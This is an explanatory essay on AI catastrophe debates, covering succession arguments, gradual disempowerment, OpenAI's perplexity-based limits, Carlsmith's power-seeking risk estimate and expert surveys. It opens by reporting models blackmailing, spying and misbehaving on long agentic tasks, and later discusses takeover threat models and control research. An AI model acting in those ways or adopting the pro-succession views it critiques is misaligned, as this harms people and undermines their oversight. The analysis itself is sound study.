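The trend across generations is also unclear. Newer models refuse the blackmail and espionage that older ones often went along with, yet some of the most capable models of 2026 behaved badly when given long, difficult tasks and a lot of freedom. Developers may have trained hard against blackmail and espionage while rewarding the persistence that leads to bad behaviour on long tasks. Barnett and colleagues expect familiar faults to become rarer with each version. Researchers could test this fairly by giving successive models the same kinds of hard task, changing the details each time so that the models can't recognise the tasks.

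Even a long record of improvement would not settle Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about the first system too powerful to stop. People could stop every system in these tests, and the attack on Hugging Face faded largely because most of the agents' runs had ended.

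## Does it matter if AI outpaces people without harming them?

Suppose AI surpasses people at almost everything and never attacks anyone. Some people would call that a success, and a few would be content for machines to replace humanity. Others worry that people could be richer and healthier than ever and still have lost the ability to decide their own future.

### Machines as successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for machines replacing people in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected that machines would one day be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and he thought of them as humanity's children. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, as ageing parents do. Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

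Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues for succession today. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists the four steps of his argument. The world has no consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass today's human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a later talk, wants people to embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He doesn't think it is imminent. NUS News, from the National University of Singapore, reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades. He also considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

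Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly holds a similar view. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* repeats a New York Times report that Page and Musk argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and that Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. These are other people's recollections, so they may misrepresent his view.

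The effective accelerationists, an online movement known as e/acc, turned the idea into a programme. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founders, writing as Beff, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing so. Its followers want to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

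These writers rely on different mixes of three claims: that value lies in intelligence or complexity, that species always give way to other species, and that resistance is futile or wrong.

### Is intelligence what has value?

Page's insult has a serious point behind it. The word "speciesist" comes from arguments about animals, where it describes people who ignore an animal's suffering because it isn't human. If a machine could suffer, ignoring its suffering because it is a machine would be just as arbitrary. But hardly anyone who thinks animals matter concludes that they should replace people. Sutton may be right that mistreating a conscious machine would be wrong, but limiting which machines people build doesn't enslave any machine.

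It is also strange to value intelligence for its own sake. By that standard, a brilliant machine that wanted only paperclips could be worth more than everyone it replaced. Turning energy into entropy is no better as a standard, since a forest fire does this much faster than a forest. Most people value intelligence for what it does for beings who can enjoy their lives, so it matters a great deal whether the successors would be conscious. If they were not, the universe could fill with intelligent machines and contain nobody to benefit. Beff says we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them, but he gives no evidence.

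### From "it will happen" to "it should"

Nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct, so humanity will probably end one day too. But that is little reason to expect extinction this century. If a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in any given century is about one in ten thousand. Beff argues that humans would never have emerged if earlier species had feared evolutionary forks. But a new branch doesn't have to eliminate the old one. Dogs descend from ancient wolves, for example, and wolves still exist.

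Moravec's comparison with children has a similar weakness. Parents choose to have children and pass on much of what they care about. A handful of companies would make this choice for everyone, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that the machines would inherit anything people value.

Sutton's remark about consensus is a fair warning, since a single determined developer could undermine an agreement. However, stopping a technology requires agreement only among those able to build it. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since the 1990s, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. The precedent is weak, because human cloning would be far less profitable than superintelligence, but it shows that people don't always build what they can. Greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring power either, as most countries aren't led by physicists.

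Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. One reader of Beff's notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. If nobody could prevent succession, people would do better to prepare for it than to resist it, but its certainty would be no reason to hurry it along. Accelerationists also can't easily appeal to inevitability while asking people to speed things up, because if human choices can bring the machines sooner, they can also delay them.

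### Living beside better players

A milder view is that people can live well beside smarter machines, as chess players already do. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, and a chess program on a phone can now beat any human. Millions of people still play. Professionals train with the programs, and spectators use them to see who is winning but come to watch people play. But Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and gave AI as a reason.

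Chess shows that an activity can still be worthwhile after machines surpass people at it. But chess is an easy case, because people play it for the sake of playing. Patients want the right diagnosis, so they will usually choose AI if it diagnoses better than doctors do. Chess programs also have no power over the players. If AI ran the chess federation, funded the sponsors and made up most of the audience, the players would depend on AI continuing to have a use for human chess.

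### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
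3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both sorts.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people may become unable to influence what happens or, in the worst case, to feed themselves.

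If AI replaced workers, most households would lose their main income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those households want. For example, the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply coffee to people in rich countries work mostly for their own benefit. They supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

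This needn't make people poor. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that serves people fell from 100% to 20%, people would be twice as rich, but the other 80% of the economy would have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to afford food in an economy that looks prosperous.

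Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs guards who won't turn on him. States funded by oil money depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and replaced its police with machines might need its citizens even less.

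Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its believers tends to die with them. AI systems, however, could keep spreading it. In a milder scenario, human culture flourishes but is still marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists produce remarkable work while their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

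Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent this, because competition would penalise cautious owners even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Some remedies would only replace the problem with a similar one. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the government, but it would no longer need them.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a state that doesn't need people will stop serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them well, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So votes and laws can survive when a state's economic need for its people falls somewhat. But pensioners have working children, and Norway still depends on its people's work, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were useful.

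*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People losing their jobs might well vote to interrupt it while their votes still counted. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Voters might therefore see little to complain about until they had already lost much of their leverage.

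### Wang's warning against a "handover"

Some of the people building these systems have expressed similar fears. On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Wang thinks the obstacles to models greatly surpassing people in every field are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

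Wang also criticised what he called lazy thinking in his own industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. This directly answers arguments like Sutton's, and it comes from someone whose job is to build superintelligence. But the post contains no plan. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang's defence is that Meta delayed its Muse model for months, and that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has asked all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of recursive self-improvement. The delay was a real sacrifice, but no laboratory has to follow Zuckerberg's request.

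### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the statement *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want these standards to apply to every developer, so that careful ones don't fall behind.

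Even with perfect alignment, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a government asked a superintelligence for a budget, the result might be excellent, but if no official could follow the reasoning, they could only accept or reject it blindly. After years of good budgets, officials would have little practice at writing their own and no way to notice if the advice got worse.

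A perfectly aligned AI would arguably want people to keep control if they wanted it. It could explain its reasoning, offer choices and refuse to decide for them. That would help, but an explanation simple enough for people to follow may leave out what matters, and the AI would choose what to leave out. People would be somewhat like children with excellent parents. They might be safe and happy, but they would rely on their parents' goodness instead of their own power. Whether that is acceptable is partly a matter of taste. Altman wrote on X that how much smarter than people AI should become is "a very deep question" for society (reproduced in NDTV Profit, 2026).

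### Perplexity as the measure

A limit on intelligence needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a week earlier as a score that all developers could share. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

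log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a coin toss. Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict enormous amounts of data, and that later training draws that intelligence out.

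Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives several of his figures. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric average) probability that a model gave to the correct token, again assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
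| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

Small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability, and Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. Regulators would therefore be choosing a threshold without knowing what models above it could do.

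Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), likes the measure but sees two obvious problems. It covers only pretraining, so it misses everything a model gains afterwards. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon had already risen about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

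Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, for a total of 80. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 80 longer tokens scores 1.0 per token, so it looks much worse. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total score by the length of the text and agreeing on a shared test set, though they would have to keep that set out of everyone's training data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that even the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

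Perplexity also has no obvious human level. People don't normally assign probabilities to tokens, so a limit "relative to people" would need another test to measure human ability. OpenAI does propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor a model. Whether people can monitor a model seems a better guide to control than any intelligence score, because a system that nobody can monitor may be harder to control than a more intelligent one that people can.

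The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment also headed *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the idea, because a limit that rises only when developers meet a condition can still stop them. But the criticism is fair of the proposal so far, because Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

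## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is, and whose judgement counts?

When experts give a percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe, they are reporting how strongly they believe one will happen. They cannot calculate it from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because there have not been any. Some experts split the question into smaller ones to reach their figure, but many just give an overall impression.

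### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can't control. He breaks the question down more carefully than most, into six premises, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
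| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

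Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He gave his third premise only 40 per cent because a system with imperfect goals can still be safe if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected tests to catch many of the problems. He also gave the fifth 40 per cent, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less severe than humans losing control.

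Readers can put in their own numbers. Someone impressed by recent progress might raise the first premise to 95 per cent, which brings the total to 7.5 per cent. If only the third premise changes, doubling it to 80 per cent doubles the total to about 10 per cent, lowering it to 10 per cent cuts the total to 1.3 per cent, and even certainty brings the total to only 13 per cent. To get a total above half, a person has to be confident of nearly every premise. Putting all six at 90 per cent gives 53 per cent.

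Carlsmith's lowest and highest plausible figures gave overall probabilities of about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. He admits his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

### The trouble with multiplying

People are reluctant to call anything more than 90 per cent likely, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower number. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, and twelve give 28 per cent. When judging a later premise, people also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, we would have learned that the precautions were poor, and should be less confident of stopping the next disaster. Carlsmith, who discusses both problems, redid the calculation as a check with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. He again got about 5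 per cent, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Another objection is that there may be many routes to disaster, while Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of catastrophe. He calls it a lower bound even for that kind, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true. Five independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, would give a 23 per cent chance of at least one disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the question may bias people towards low answers. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe will occur, but the reviewer would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reached 2070 unharmed but still had no reliable way to control its machines would count as a success only on the first question.

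In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive: AI powerful enough to destroy us proves too hard to build, people ban the research, the machines' goals turn out to be harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 41 per cent.

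This is the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, because every way of denying one of his premises is a survival story. But the burden of argument moves to people who expect humanity to survive. A reader who finds each step towards disaster speculative may find a worldwide ban, or perfect monitoring of machines cleverer than the people monitoring them, speculative too. Still, doubt about the routes to either outcome doesn't prove that the outcome won't happen.

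A figure like 5.1 per cent also looks much more precise than it is, since it comes from six guesses that could each be off by tens of percentage points. As one commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out, a narrow definition of the risk makes it look smaller by moving some dangers into another category. Carlsmith still prefers numbers, rightly, because one reader might take a phrase like "significant risk" to mean 1 per cent and another 40. The six numbers are more useful than their product, because two people can compare their own estimates for each step and find out where they disagree.

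### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, whose counterarguments to the case for danger appeared earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, roughly 14 per cent of the 20,000 or so invited. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

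Few respondents were straightforward pessimists. Most (68 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the group sent 19,874 invitations, got a 10 per cent response rate and analysed 1,580 replies. On the same question, the median answer doubled to 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very large figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

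Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not reply, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But even if researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up about 34 per cent of those invited, compared with 51 per cent of those who replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

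The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and others only about cases where people fail to control AI. The narrower question got the higher median, 10 per cent against 5, although the outcome it describes can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Wording also affects the dates researchers give. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated. So a change of a few points between surveys means little, and even the doubling since 2023 should be read with care.

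Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Asking someone for the probability of extinction does suggest that the probability is worth estimating. Researchers at University College London used open questions instead, and the Intelligibberish blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its title from the result. But people asked to name their worries will usually mention the likely ones. Most drivers asked what worries them about a car journey would mention traffic before a fatal crash, yet they still wear seat belts. The open question measures what is on researchers' minds,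 while AI Impacts measured what they say when asked directly about extinction.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 49 per cent expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on what seems to be the same poll that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With only 103 respondents, sampling error alone is nearly ten points either way.

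There is more agreement on safety research. About 70 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey wanted it to have a higher priority than it had, though TIME exaggerated in its profile *Katja Grace* when it wrote that they "all agree" on the need to prioritise it. The question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so the result doesn't show how many wanted more work on extinction in particular.

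### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about catastrophe. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

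Understanding the arguments may make people worry, but it is equally possible that people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject. Similarly, most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but few atheists accept this as proof that God exists. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem in his own case, since he discussed AI risk most with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were in that group because they were concerned.

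Field's result weakens one use of the surveys, because a low estimate from a researcher who has never encountered the main argument for danger is not an informed reply to it. Several of Carlsmith's premises are also about how companies, governments and armies will behave once they have AI, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on that.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by including superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates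 hardly changed.

A good record of forecasting elections and wars is real evidence of judgement, though those questions resolve within a few years. Superforecasters have done less well on AI. They gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. An AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated what AI could do, which is a reason to think danger might arrive sooner than they estimate, but it is not direct evidence about whether capable machines would turn on people. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panels about a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, calls these surveys the best attempt it knows of to estimate the risk. It says AI will "probably not" kill us all, but calls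 the odds worryingly high.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from hundreds of language models to AI Impacts' question. The 10% result matches the 2024 median, but the models' training data presumably included text about these surveys, so their answers are closer to a repetition of the survey results than to an independent estimate.

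### Numbers that answer different questions

News reports often list these percentages together as though they measured the same thing. Insiders' estimates vary especially widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the weeks after Coxon's resignation, including those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. New Humanist gives Dario Amodei's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in technology, policy and ethics. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the specialists' estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

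| Whose estimate | Of what | By when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| The 272 specialists | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
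| Amodei | AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | No date | 10–25% |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Three of these rows include 10 per cent, but for very different events. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so AI could cause what the specialists call a "catastrophe" without killing anybody. Williams's 70 per cent assumes that nobody intervenes, and he could give a far lower number for the future he expects.

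The time frame of an estimate matters just as much. New Humanist reports that Geoffrey Hinton put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10 per cent within 30 years. In 2026, according to NDTV, he told the BBC that 10 per cent, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable". If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the shorter time frame triples the yearly risk, from about 0.35 to about 1 per cent.

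### What the public thinks

The polls of September 2026 came after a summer of alarming news, but many Americans were already pessimistic. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three per cent thought it likely that people would lose control of AI. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

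"Somewhat likely" is vague, and someone may choose it without having a percentage in mind. Poll respondents can also express concern about AI without having to choose it over other risks. British pollsters used a harder test, asking people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction. New Humanist reports that the share naming AI rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023.

The public is not well placed to estimate the chance that training produces a machine with hostile goals. But the people who would bear the risk have at least as much standing as the experts to judge how much danger is acceptable. That judgement depends on more than the probability, since two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can disagree about whether a cure for cancer is worth that risk. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating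 AI or slowing it down. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, and "regulating or slowing" covers everything from labelling rules to a ban.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many warnings about AI come from people who sell it, and those warnings may be a sales pitch. In November 2026 Yann LeCun accused Dario Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", as NDTV reports. Open models, which anybody can download and run, compete with Anthropic's products. LeCun is describing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. He says the habit goes back to 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI and the company held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

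Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, wrote in Zeteo that the warnings resemble the plot of a science fiction film and that the companies are not the most trustworthy sources on where AI is going. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and the companies benefit if investors believe that.

This criticism has some merit. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. New Humanist describes a pattern in which AI leaders believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that their rivals' will destroy it. In 2016 Elon Musk warned that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and he now says that people can trust his own company, xAI, to build superintelligence. Amodei replies that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he calls the harmless ones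 a public good. But he wants more caution about powerful ones, and any rule against releasing those would still help Anthropic.

Marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings in general, though. Good described the danger in 1965, when there was nothing to sell. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement are independent of the industry. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely. The AI Impacts surveys are a better test because they don't depend on who chose to warn publicly. AI Impacts drew its sample from academic venues where the leading companies publish less and less, and according to Portfolio, it thinks those companies' researchers are probably under-represented. Half of the respondents, who were mostly from outside those companies, put the risk at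 10 per cent or more.

Not everyone inside the companies behaves like a salesman either. Coxon left before his shares vested. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said many executives soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post). The non-profit Palisade Research has since published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories. In one, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, calls that absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Palisade found these people through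 its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the interviews are better evidence that these employees are sincere than that their views are common.

### The sceptics have interests too

The same suspicion applies to people who play down the danger. Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI regulation, has invested in OpenAI and Palantir, and New Humanist notes that one could easily dismiss him for it. LeCun's new company is pursuing a different method from the one his opponents use, so he gains if people believe language models are overrated. Barnett and his colleagues, who attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book, run a company that aims to automate work.

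But both scepticism and alarm would remain, with their reasons largely unchanged, if we removed investors and everyone else with a financial stake from the argument. Among the sceptics, Dietterich objected to the survey as an academic, Stilgoe studies science policy at a university, and Thorstad is a philosopher with no AI company to protect. Marx earns a living from criticising the industry, which gives him an audience to please but no reason to want AI built quickly. People whose careers depend on the danger being real, including many at safety organisations, also have an audience to please, and Carlsmith notes that he chose to work on existential risk for a foundation that funds such work.

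Suspecting the motive behind a warning is also a weaker reason to dismiss the danger than people think. Suppose I put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and then a company warns of it. If I believe the company would give that warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives me no information and my estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Only someone who had raised their estimate because of earlier company warnings should lower it again. The sensible response to a suspect warning is to check the evidence for the danger itself.

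People's motives for making a claim matter most when outsiders can't check it. They matter for Anthropic's own ratings of how much research Claude leads, but hardly at all for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outsiders have checked.

Most of the argument about extinction doesn't depend on private information of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and neither of them knows the answers to those questions, whoever employs him.

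## Does safety get too much of the field's attention?

One way to test this complaint is to count the papers, people and money devoted to AI safety. All three are small compared with the totals for the AI field as a whole, but how small depends heavily on what counts as safety.

### Papers

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, is one of the broadest counts of AI safety research. By its count, researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. Safety research grew about fourfold in that time, but AI research as a whole also grew. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, so other researchers do read this work.

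ETO defines safety very broadly. Its earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from) among the field's themes. The 2 per cent therefore includes much of the work that critics of extinction talk want more of. It leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

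A newer count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted 55,794 accepted papers by subject, using their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019, 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. This count puts fairness and factual reliability in separate categories, so a looser definition of safety does not explain the higher figure. The claim that hardly any AI researchers work on safety is therefore out of date, at least for these conferences.

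Most of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 are not about machines turning on people. Of these papers, 657 concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, or limiting the damage a model could do even if it were hostile.

### What safety researchers work on

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined what safety research contains. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. From the 2,783 papers they found, they kept the 383 that gave safe AI as a motivation and had lessons beyond one narrow application. They then sorted those papers by the kind of risk each addressed.

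The largest of the eight groups deals with noise and outliers. A typical problem is an image classifier that fails because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The next largest deals with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including privacy violations and networks whose reasoning nobody can follow. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own reward. Papers that directly discuss extinction make up only part of this group.

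Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety mostly continues the ordinary safety engineering of fields such as aviation. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction will put off researchers who care about safety but doubt predictions of extinction, and will lead people who reject those predictions to resist safety measures too.

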